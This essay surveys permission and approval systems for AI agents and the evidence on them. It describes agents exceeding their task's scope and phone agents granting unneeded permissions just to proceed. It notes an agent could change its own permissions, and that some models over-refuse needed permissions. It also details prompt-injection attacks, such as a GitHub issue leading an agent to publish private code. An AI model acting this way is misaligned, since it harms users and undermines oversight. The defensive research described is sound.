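Published miss rates for auto mode range from zero to 81%. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports the highest rate, which comes from AmPermBench, a test built around deliberately ambiguous requests. Anthropic published most of the others, including results from outside firms it worked with.

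| Test | What it sampled | Result | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first report | 52 real cases of overreach from employees' sessions | 17% missed | Anthropic |
| AmPermBench | Ambiguous requests that could lead an agent to exceed its task | Up to 81% missed; 36.8% of actions outside the reviewer's reach | Outside researchers |
| Apollo Research's tests | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 12% missed, then 7% after changes | Apollo Research with Anthropic, which published the result |
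| Flagged sessions | Sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4% with auto mode and 6.3% with manual approval | Anthropic |

Anthropic's 17% is about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

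AmPermBench focuses on this weakness. *Approval Laundering* (2026), a study of how approved actions can differ from what runs, notes that the benchmark covers only actions outside the task's scope. Ambiguous requests make it especially hard to tell what the user has agreed to, so a much higher miss rate is unsurprising.

The benchmark also exposes a gap in what auto mode reviews. An agent can often make the same change by running a command or editing a file, but edits in the project folder don't go to the reviewer. If the 81% counts unreviewed actions as misses, and dangerous actions went unreviewed as often as the others, the reviewer would have missed about 70% of the dangerous actions it received. The file-editing gap would then explain only part of the result.

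Apollo Research's attacks were more blatant. Anthropic describes them as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the reviewer had less reason to think that the user wanted them. The drop in the miss rate from 12% to 7% was measured partly on attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic before Anthropic improved the reviewer. On a separate set that Anthropic never received, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Those changes would lower a 12% miss rate to just under 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks.

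The figures for flagged sessions give the share in which a model judged that the agent had done something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly requested, so they aren't miss rates. This share depends on how many harmless sessions the safety system also flags. For example, if each mode produced 24 seriously harmful sessions, but the system flagged 1,000 auto-mode sessions and 381 manual ones, the shares would be 2.4% and 6.3%. Auto mode was also still optional in May and June, so its users may have worked on different tasks from other users.

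The lowest miss rate comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks turned off, so there were almost no successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent. The Codex results are better evidence of what a reviewer can add. Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version of auto-review, which could change that result.

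### When the user did ask for it

A reviewer can also judge the user's wishes correctly and still allow harm. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to run a database update. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested, but the update also deleted three tables. In another case, a deployment tool overwrote the project's source code. The paper proposes running such commands in a sandbox first and giving the reviewer a short report of their effects. In the first case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify a block. Decisions took about three seconds, roughly as long as without the report.

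*Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access agent defences leave open, found that auto mode allowed every tested call when the instruction came from the user's own input. Users would mostly want this, and Anthropic says its reviewer never approves some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even on request. But it could be a problem for someone who pastes in her landlord's email instead of connecting her mailbox. Any malicious instruction in the email would then be part of her own message, and the reviewer might treat it as her request.

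### An inattentive user or a predictable rule

Anthropic argues that the fair comparison is with "an average user clicking through prompts", and by that standard its 89% is a large improvement over the testers' 13.6%. Anthropic was more cautious in its first report, where it called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off the checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

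The argument makes a better case for offering auto mode than for making it the default. When it was optional, careful reviewers could ignore it. Now they have to turn it off, and a newcomer may never learn that manual review would suit her work better.

The comparison also depends on the kind of danger. People who reviewed every action in Yan's simulation blocked about 60% of overreach, compared with 83% for the model reviewer on Anthropic's 52 cases and the 19% implied by the worst AmPermBench result. These tests used different actions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a person has the greatest advantage when a request is ambiguous, because she knows what she meant.

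Michael and Roesner object that a model's decisions are opaque, can vary from one occasion to the next and leave users little control. The opacity objection applies most strongly to the Claude chatbot, which created an email draft without revealing that a model had approved it. Claude Code shows which mode is active and lets users print the reviewer's default rules, but they still can't tell from a rule against sending "sensitive data" how the model will classify a particular file.

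A reviewer's answer can vary with the conversation and the underlying model, and this variation is harder to fix. Anthropic's first report tested a reviewer that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the default is now usually Sonnet 5. A user who once saw the reviewer block an action can't be sure it will do so again.

Users have more control in Claude Code than this criticism suggests. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* confirms that never rules and explicit ask rules apply before the reviewer decides, and that organisations can change what the reviewer trusts, blocks and allows. A developer could forbid the actions she never wants, keep prompts for a few important ones and leave the rest to the reviewer. The prompts would still be a weak point, since participants in Yan's simulation approved 46% of the overreach that a model referred to them.

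### When the agent presses "Allow" itself

Auto mode and auto-review at least separate the agent that proposes an action from the model that approves it. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this separation matters because an agent trained to finish tasks may treat a request for approval as another obstacle. This problem can arise directly for an agent that operates a phone, because the phone's permission dialogs appear on a screen the agent controls.

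*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how four models respond to permission dialogs. The researchers gave them 67 ordinary tasks in five Android apps, such as setting an alarm or creating a calendar event. A permission dialog appeared at the third step, and the agent had no instructions on how to answer it. Each task was run with four kinds of request, for 1,072 trials in total.

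The table shows how often each model granted permission. The last three rows are approximate because they combine the published rates for each app, weighted by its number of tasks.

| How far the task needed the permission | Example when setting an alarm | Gemini | Qwen | Doubao | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | Notifications, so the alarm can alert the user | 100% | 96% | 74% | 68% |
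| Slightly relevant | Location, for time zones and weather | 71% | 74% | 39% | 43% |
| Irrelevant | Contacts, to share alarms with friends | 70% | 57% | 31% | 22% |
| Unnecessary and highly sensitive | Microphone, to stop alarms by voice | 67% | 38% | 9% | 12% |

GPT-5 and Doubao became much more cautious as the requests became less relevant and more sensitive. Gemini treated the three kinds of unnecessary request almost the same. Three outside experts judged the requests without seeing the models' answers, and a majority agreed that the agent should refuse every unnecessary one or leave it to the user. They disagreed about one supposedly necessary permission, which let the Contacts app make phone calls while the agent was only looking someone up.

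The models answered the same dialog differently depending on the surrounding task. In one test, the Calendar app requested access to the user's contacts so the user could share playlists, which makes little sense for a calendar. The four models granted this request in 6 of 41 trials during a music task and in 43 of 56 during a calendar task. In one trial, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that it didn't see the connection but needed to allow the request in order to proceed, though such reasoning may not reveal how a model decides.

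The app's name also affected the models' decisions. In another test during calendar tasks, the models granted a permission to Calendar in 26 of 32 trials, but never granted it when the same dialog named a music app. Refusing the music app was often sensible, but the result also suggests that a malicious app could gain access by posing as the one the agent is using.

The researchers then tried two additions to the agent's instructions. A short one told it to ask itself, "does my current task actually require this?" A longer one told it to identify the task and the permission, decide whether the permission was strictly necessary, and refuse it if not.

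| Model | Needed: no addition | Needed: short | Needed: longer | Unneeded: no addition | Unneeded: short | Unneeded: longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 94% | 32% | 69% | 23% | 0% |
| Qwen | 96% | 93% | 53% | 56% | 18% | 1.5% |
| Doubao | 74% | 68% | 28% | 27% | 16% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 35% | 16% | 26% | 3% | 0% |

The short instruction worked well for Gemini and Qwen, which refused far more unnecessary requests and still granted most of the necessary ones. But it made GPT-5 refuse about two thirds of the permissions its tasks needed. The longer instruction almost eliminated unnecessary grants but caused every model to refuse many legitimate requests. With it, GPT-5 refused every notification request from the Clock app, although an alarm may be useless if it can't alert the user.

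If half of all requests were necessary, Gemini would answer about 35% of requests wrongly with no added instruction, 14% with the short instruction and 34% with the longer one. The longer instruction would barely reduce its mistakes, though most people would prefer a failed alarm to an app that can listen through the microphone.

The researchers suggest separating permission decisions from the task, as auto mode and auto-review do. But separation alone doesn't produce good judgement. In a small test with Calendar, they asked each model only to judge whether the permission was strictly necessary. The models granted none of the irrelevant requests but only 4 of the 32 necessary ones. The prompt told them to refuse whenever they were uncertain, so a less strict version might do better. These results all come from artificial dialogs in five apps, and agents might behave differently when an app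 actually stops working without a permission.

Another solution is to keep the agent from answering these dialogs. When Codex operates a desktop, OpenAI still asks the user to approve Codex's access to each app. Claude Code's reviewer blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's window, since the agent could otherwise change its own permissions. Similarly, a phone could let only the user answer its permission dialogs if, as with the file picker, it can tell the user's taps from the agent's.

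## Why separate permissions miss dangerous combinations

A permission prompt usually covers one action, and a switch covers one source or group of sources. A series of individually reasonable permissions can still make an agent dangerous, because some risks come from the combination of things it can reach. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three things that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can put an instruction where the agent will read it, and the agent may send the user's data to the attacker. If any of the three is missing, the attacker can't steal data this way.

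It is easy to overlook the ways an agent can send data out. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", points out that a tool can leak data if it can request a web page, load an image or show the user a link. Each of these uses a web address, and a manipulated agent can write private data into the address of a site the attacker controls.

### How a bug report exposed private code

In one of Willison's examples, researchers reported in 2025 an attack on agents connected to GitHub's MCP server. An attacker could file an issue (a problem report) in a public repository and include instructions for any agent that read it. If a user's agent read the issue, it could follow those instructions, open the user's private repositories and publish their contents in a pull request.

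Reading issues, reading the user's own code and opening a pull request are all routine for a coding agent. The token's broad scope allowed all three, but three narrow permissions granted separately would have allowed them too. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from the combination of permissions the agent holds, not from any single call.

A confirmation prompt might not have revealed the problem either. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that an action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. "Open a pull request" looks harmless unless the prompt also shows that the text came from a private repository. Email has the same weakness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that if an organisation permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message.

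According to Willison, vendors promptly fixed almost all such flaws in their own products, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. They can't do this for a user who connects one company's mail tool to another company's web tool.

### Six switches, 64 combinations

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

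- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

A person or some other reliable check must supervise any agent that needs all three properties. The last property is broader than Willison's condition that an agent can send data out, because it also covers actions such as deleting an appointment.

Suppose an assistant has six switches, each narrower than most real ones.

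| Switch | Can strangers put text in it? | Does it give access to private data? | Can it change something or send data out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send mail | No | No | Yes |
| Read files the user wrote | No | Yes | No |
| Create calendar events | No | No | Yes |
| Search the web | Yes | No | Yes, in the search query |
| Read bank transactions | Yes, in the payment reference | Yes | No |

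No single switch gives the agent all three properties, but 46 of the 64 (2⁶) possible settings of the six switches do. Seven of the 15 possible pairs of switches are enough on their own. The user sets each switch separately, and no switch shows which of the 64 settings she has reached. For example, web search and access to her files together give the agent all three properties, even though web search seems harmless by itself. The files contain private data, a web page can supply the malicious instruction, and a search query can carry the data out.

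In some products, one switch lets an agent both read and send mail. Turning on that switch alone breaks the rule, because strangers can write to the mailbox, it holds private correspondence, and the agent can send messages from it. Meta's own example is a hypothetical assistant like this, called Email-Bot. Meta suggests three ways to make it safer, and each would affect the landlord task differently.

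| Property removed | Change to Email-Bot | Effect on the landlord task |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | It misses a message sent from the landlord's new address |
| Private data | It works in a test environment without real mail | It can't find the message |
| Unsupervised external action | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The user has to confirm the new event |

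The landlord task has all three properties even if the agent never sends mail, because the agent reads a mailbox that strangers can write to and then changes the calendar. Meta's rule therefore requires supervision. Asking the user to confirm the event is the least disruptive option, but Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and the rule doesn't make users any better at checking.

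AWS's *AI and agent security in Amazon Quick* uses a stricter test for the company's workplace assistant. It treats the assistant as a concern if it can both read content from outside the organisation's control and take a consequential action. This makes sense when the attacker wants to cause damage, since he can have an agent delete something without reading any secrets.

### What the agent has already read

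Suppose the user turns on access to her files and asks what notice she must give under her tenancy agreement. She then turns file access off, turns web search on and asks about the law. The two sources were never on together, so checking the current switches would reveal no problem. But the text of the agreement is still in the agent's context, the material the model reads before each step. A malicious web page could make the agent copy parts of the agreement into its next search.

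The reverse order is safer. If she searches first, turns search off and then turns on file access, a malicious instruction may still be in the context, but the agent cannot send the agreement out. Meta allows this kind of one-way change within a session, provided the agent loses its ability to communicate before it reaches private data. The instruction could still distort the agent's answer, and the protection ends if she turns search back on.

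Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that software keep a record of every property the agent has had since the session began, including properties that came from access it has since given up. They call such properties "sticky". The software clears the record only when the agent's context is discarded, and the agent can't escape the record by starting a new session. If the agent hands work to another agent, that agent inherits the record.

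Even a new conversation may be affected by earlier ones. AWS warns that its assistant's memory persists across sessions and can influence later answers and actions.

### Labels that follow the data

The Rule of Two applies to a whole session, so it can't distinguish a search for tenancy law from a search that contains the user's tenancy agreement. Information-flow control can make this distinction because it tracks each piece of data. Dorothy Denning described the underlying mathematics in 1976, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents.

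The software begins by giving each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is trusted only if everything in it was trusted, and only people allowed to read every part may read the result. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the permitted readers of two documents, the readers of a text based on both are

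*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂.

In the landlord task, the labels might look like this:

| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord's message | No | User, landlord |
| Tenancy agreement | Yes | User, landlord, flatmate |
| Bank statement in the user's files | Yes | User |
| Note based on the message and the agreement | No | User, landlord |
| Note based on all three | No | User |

Before each tool call, the software checks the labels. One policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another allows the agent to send data only if every recipient may read it. Under the second policy, the agent could send the landlord the note based on his message and the agreement, but not the one that also draws on the bank statement.

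The check on readers only limits where the data can go. It doesn't prevent prompt injection, since a stranger's text could still make the agent send the landlord something pointless. The check on trust covers the agent's decision to send it.

Before a tool sends data, a system can check whether the recipient is on the list of permitted readers and whether the instruction is free of untrusted influence. It can require both checks to pass or accept either. Accepting either helps with a problem that capabilities alone did not solve. Suppose a user asks the agent to email her bank statement to her accountant, who is not on the list. The software allows the message because the instruction came from her and nothing untrusted has influenced it. If a stranger's email has influenced the agent, the software refuses to send the statement to anyone outside the list.

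Costa and colleagues note that information can still leak because the labels follow data that the agent copies, but not what someone can infer from its behaviour. If the agent sends a reply only when the user's balance is low, the recipient learns something about the balance even though the reply doesn't mention it.

### When the labels spread too far

The oldest practical objection to this method is that restrictive labels spread until the software can do almost nothing. Agents are especially prone to this because the model reads the whole conversation before each step. Once the landlord's message enters the context, everything the model writes afterwards counts as untrusted, including the call that creates the event.

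Costa and colleagues added labels and checks to an ordinary agent and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack messaging environments. The share of tasks the agent completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack.

Their remedy is to keep untrusted data out of the main model's context. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and acts while another, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. In Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, the landlord task could run as follows:

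1. The agent fetches the message. The software stores the text in a variable, a named container, and shows the planning model only its name.
2. The planning model asks the isolated model whether the message proposes a meeting. The isolated model may answer only yes or no.
3. The planning model looks at the answer. A malicious message can make it wrong, but can't add an instruction to it.
4. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and time into another variable.
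5. The planning model creates the event using that variable, without reading its contents.

The answer in step 3 is still untrusted, so the policy has to make an exception for a single yes or no. The message can also supply a wrong time or make the agent create an unnecessary event. But it can't make the planning model look for bank statements, because that model never reads the message. A policy can also require a trusted source for only some details. For example, the user might let the message determine the meeting time but not the guest list.

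### What CaMeL and FIDES cost

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading even more firmly. Its planning model sees the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program before the agent reads any untrusted data (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). An injected instruction can therefore change a value the program uses but can't add a step. A separate interpreter runs the program, and an isolated model extracts information when the program calls for it. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, then checks these records at every tool call.

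This makes CaMeL less flexible. If the landlord's message says that the address is in the tenancy agreement, the agent won't look there unless the plan already included that step. FIDES lets the planning model open a variable and read the message, but the software then treats the context as untrusted and restricts what the agent can do next.

The table gives Costa and colleagues' results with GPT-4o, an older model. They measured task completion without attacks, and their attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark wrongly scored as successes.

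| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and checks only | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables recovered some of the lost tasks, but far from all. The simple average completion rate across the four environments is about 84% with no protection, 42% with labels and checks, and 50% with FIDES. A better model narrows the gap. In the travel tasks, for example, FIDES completed 68% with OpenAI's o1 model and 41% with GPT-4o.

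The zeros show that the checks work when the labels are right. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every place an attack could come from. A company would have to label its data without knowing the attacks. It could treat the body of every email as untrusted, which is safer but restricts more tasks.

Variables also stopped many attacks without any checks. FIDES allowed only 21 attacks with its checks turned off, compared with 20 for a simpler defence that removes tools the task doesn't seem to need. The checks stopped the remaining attacks, because without them the planning model could open an untrusted variable and then carry on as usual.

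CaMeL still checks one call at a time, though it tracks the history of the data in each call. Some rules concern the whole sequence of calls. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a security team requires an agent to close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks CaMeL's program against such rules before any tool runs. If a possible path through the program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model, which can then repair the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to make this check feasible, so it can reject some safe plans.

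### Asking the user less often

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons make the drawbacks of information-flow control look larger than they are. They report that CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but the protected agents had to finish without help. In practice, an agent without these protections often needs approval for consequential actions. Counting approvals as well as completed tasks gives a fairer comparison.

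PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES and gives the planning model the labels and policies, so the model can look for a plan that won't need approval. Before opening an untrusted variable, the model is expected to explain why it needs to and what it will do next.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse data instead of approving each action based on it. Suppose an email lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential tool call. If the user endorses the email, the software treats it as trusted, and the agent can do all ten tasks without prompting her for each one.

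On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o4-mini model, PRUDENTIA needed an average total of 19.2 approvals for the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% compared with 75.7%). With the o3-mini model, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action.

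The tasks completed without approval matter most for users who approve nearly everything, because protection on those tasks doesn't depend on anyone's answer. For tasks that need approval, Kolluri and colleagues assume that people stop every malicious action, but the professional testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands. Endorsement may also be harder to get right than approving a single action, because the user has to judge a whole email before she sees what the agent will do with it. If she endorses a malicious email, the agent can carry out all its instructions.

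### Labels on web pages

Browser agents are harder to protect because a single page can mix trusted text, private data and strangers' comments. A shop's page may show the price, the customer's saved card and a review with instructions for agents to email the card details to someone. Isolating websites from each other wouldn't solve this, since the attack and the data are on the same site. It would also block legitimate tasks, such as copying prices from several shops into a note.

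In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose that website operators label the parts of their pages. The shop would mark the review as untrusted and list which sites may receive the card details. The agent's software would hide the review and the card details from the planning model until the model asked to see them. If untrusted text had influenced the agent, it would then need approval before clicking or submitting a form on a site where the user may have an account.

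Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 simulated websites, with 56 ordinary tasks, 56 attacks and five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker controls the model's output whenever the model reads untrusted text. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while a defence based on keeping websites apart let through 53% to 73% of attacks, depending on the model.

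SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. With two of the five models, it completed more tasks on average than any other arrangement tested, including no protection. This suggests that information-flow control can reduce task completion less than the FIDES results imply. However, SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal user who recognises every unsafe request.

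The method depends on operators labelling their pages correctly and keeping those labels up to date. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for people with disabilities. Operators may have less reason to label their pages until many agents use the labels. SPIDES records which websites may receive data, so it can't always distinguish between recipients on the same site, such as the landlord and a stranger on a mail site.

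### Tasks that need all three

Useful assistants often need private data, outside text and the ability to act. Someone who gives an assistant access to her mailbox probably wants it to read messages from other people and act on them. If the Rule of Two banned this combination outright, it would prevent much of what she wanted the assistant to do.

Information-flow control partly solves this, because the agent can have all three as long as untrusted text doesn't decide what it does with private data. The agent can take the time of the event from the landlord's message without taking instructions from it. But sometimes the user wants the agent to follow instructions in what it reads. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and carry out its instructions, and FIDES blocks many of these tasks by design. If the user asks an assistant to "do whatever the landlord needs",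 no label can show which of his requests she would have wanted. She has to approve the actions, endorse the message or state more clearly what the agent may do.

Meta accepts that some tasks don't fit its rule well, especially background work, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. It suggests tools could declare which of the three properties they have. A host could then warn a user who turns on web search that her files are already connected, and offer to start a new session without them. This would give her information that the separate switches don't, but she would still have to respond to a prompt.

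These defences also do not protect against an agent's own mistakes. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change their password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES changed the password after seeing a large amount, without reading the payment's description. It allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced the decision. Kolluri and colleagues therefore claim only that information-flow control can replace approvals meant to stop attacks, not those meant to catch errors.

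Willison pointed out in 2025 that these protections also don't help people who combine tools themselves, because developers must build them into the application. He advised these users to avoid the three-part combination entirely. For many assistants, that means connecting a mailbox for reading or for sending, but not both.

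## Permissions cut to the task and enforced outside the model

The landlord task requires permission to find and read one message and to create one event. If software could infer these permissions from the user's request and withhold all others, connecting a mailbox for both reading and sending would be much less risky, because the agent could send mail only during tasks that require it. Several research systems now attempt to limit permissions in this way.

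### The smallest sufficient set

*CreepScope* (2026) offers a notation for the problem. At step *t* of a task, *P*\*ₜ is the smallest set of permissions the agent needs, and *A*ₜ is the set it can actually use. Its excess at that step is

*A*ₜ \ *P*\*ₜ,

which means everything in *A*ₜ that is not in *P*\*ₜ. A more lenient measure also subtracts whatever the remaining steps will need. While the agent reads the landlord's message, its permission to create events is excess by the strict measure but not by the lenient one. Once the event exists, its permission to read mail is excess by both.

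A program outside the model then has to enforce the permitted set by checking each tool call against it and rejecting any call that doesn't fit. The model can't change the program or the set, so an attacker who misleads the model still can't get past this check, as with operating-system capabilities.

A task can have more than one smallest set of permissions, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out. Google publishes the scopes that authorise each method of 517 APIs. When Google lists several scopes for a method, any one is enough, and the developer chooses which to request. Suppose an agent needs the name of one file. One scope might let it see the names of all the user's files, while another might let it read and change only the files she has opened with the assistant. Neither scope includes the other, so somebody has to judge which is riskier.

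### Who can say what a task needs

Users know what they want but rarely express it as permissions, and the permissions they do grant may be too broad. In an example from *Options, Not Clicks*, a standing permission for a file tool covers deleting files as well as listing them.

Developers know what each tool does, but they must set permissions before anyone makes a request. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) criticises common agent frameworks for treating a tool's availability as authorisation to use it.

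Administrators can forbid actions across an organisation, but their policies may have gaps. *NOMOS* (2026) presents software that turns a written policy into checks on tool calls. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, these checks cut the measured attack success rate from 46.5% to zero for one model, though some injected payments still went to the user's existing payees. In a travel task, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address she had named in her request, and the written policy didn't forbid this.

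A model can read the actual request, but it may misjudge what the request requires. On Tu and Tu's AuthBench benchmark, leading models withheld access that tasks needed and granted access they didn't need. A stranger's text can also manipulate the model's judgement if the model has already read it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) avoids this in a coding agent by having the model predict the necessary permissions before it sees any text from the project. The host turns that prediction into a limit for the whole task. A malicious file can't influence the limit, but the model has to make its prediction before it has looked at the problem.

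### Progent: rules over tools and their arguments

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that scopes can't express what a task authorises, however finely a service divides them. A scope can allow payments, but a request to pay the rent authorises one payment, to one person, for one amount. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) write permissions at this level of detail. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on its arguments. A rule might allow `send_email` only when the recipient is the landlord.

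In Progent, a model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and the list of available tools. A conventional program then checks every tool call. It applies forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that matches neither. The agent receives an explanation of each refusal and can try something else.

The model may propose new rules as the agent learns more. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, compares the calls allowed by the old and new rules. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

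*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Otherwise the change would allow something new and needs approval. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

| What the agent has learned | Proposed rules | What Progent does |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's request | Search for Alice's email with that subject | Starts with this policy |
| The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack | Also read recent mail, look up the Slack name and post a message | Asks for approval |
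| The user's Slack name is "alice" | Post only to "alice" | Narrows the policy automatically |
| A recent email tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger | Perhaps also send email | Asks for approval if the model proposes this |

The solver can detect that the second and fourth changes both add permissions, but it can't determine which one the user wants. Both come from text in an email. The person or program that approves the changes has to distinguish them.

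Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. On both, the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo added permissions and would have needed approval.

In these tests, Progent accepted every proposed expansion to simulate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the low attack rates reflect how well the model wrote and updated the rules. This is encouraging for people who approve nearly everything, but the 1.0% figure still depends on a model's judgement. Even without later changes, the first policy cut attack success to 2.5%. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, though a researcher reviewing policies in an experiment is likely to be more careful than a tired user.

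The AgentDojo tests also allowed non-sensitive read-only tools throughout, so they provide little evidence of how well Progent limits what an agent reads. Progent cannot stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task requires, such as text on a product page that leads a shopping agent to choose a worse product.

### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes

In *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), the agent submits a plan listing the tool calls it intends to make. MiniScope then calculates the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers those calls, rather than relying on a model to choose permissions. It asks the user for any scopes she hasn't yet granted, then checks each call against what she has approved, without the agent ever seeing her credentials.

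The calculation is an integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which each scope is either chosen or not. Let *x*ₛ be 1 if the set includes scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *w*ₛ measure how sensitive the scope is. In general form, the problem is to minimise

Σₛ *w*ₛ*x*ₛ,

subject to the condition that at least one chosen scope covers each call in the plan. MiniScope treats a scope as more sensitive if it supports more tool calls. In the invented example below, a scope's weight is simply the number of calls it supports.

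| Scope | Calls it supports | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| `mail.read` | Search, read | 2 |
| `mail.send` | Send | 1 |
| `mail.full` | Search, read, send, delete | 4 |
| `calendar.read` | View events | 1 |
| `calendar.events` | View, create and delete events | 3 |
| `calendar.full` | View, create and delete events; share the calendar | 4 |

For the landlord task, the agent has to search mail, read a message and create an event. The lowest-weight set of scopes that allows this is `mail.read` and `calendar.events`, with a total weight of 5. If the user then types "tell him yes", the agent also has to send mail. Adding `mail.send` brings the total to 6, while replacing `mail.read` with `mail.full` brings it to 7, so the solver adds `mail.send`. Minimising the number of scopes instead would have selected `mail.full`, which also lets the agent delete mail.

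Even the best set of scopes allows more than the task needs, because MiniScope can't be more precise than the scopes it works with. The agent only has to create an event, but `calendar.events` also lets it delete events.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope, which finds the smallest set of permissions a task needs, on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. When they asked language models to find that set instead, proprietary models reached 70% to 83% optimality and open models 20% to 34%. MiniScope added 1% to 7% to the running time. Its solver also found six existing connectors that had more access than they needed.

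In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. This is better than asking about every method, but it could still mean many prompts. MiniScope also relies on the user to answer them correctly. If a malicious message leads the agent to plan to forward bank statements, the solver finds the smallest set of scopes that allows forwarding, and the user has to notice that her task doesn't require forwarding. If she has already granted `mail.send` so that the agent can answer the landlord, she won't see another prompt.

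### AC4A: parts of a calendar or web page

AC4A, the system by Sharma and Grossman, can limit an agent to part of the data behind a tool. Each application arranges its data in a tree. A calendar might use years, months and days, so that the permission to create events on 15 October 2026 is

`Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15)`, create.

The application also supplies two functions. One takes a tool call with its arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. The other subtracts the permissions the agent holds from those the call needs. For example, if the user lets the agent read October's events and it requests events from 26 October to 8 November, the subtraction leaves 1 to 8 November. AC4A then refuses the call and shows the user which permissions are missing.

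For a browser agent, a configuration file links parts of a web page to the same permissions that AC4A uses for APIs. AC4A hides any linked part that the agent lacks permission to see. In Outlook's web calendar, for example, it uses the month shown on the page to determine which permission the event grid requires. One permission can cover both the calendar's API and its website. This closes the gap that let ChatGPT's agent mode reach Gmail without the connector's permission.

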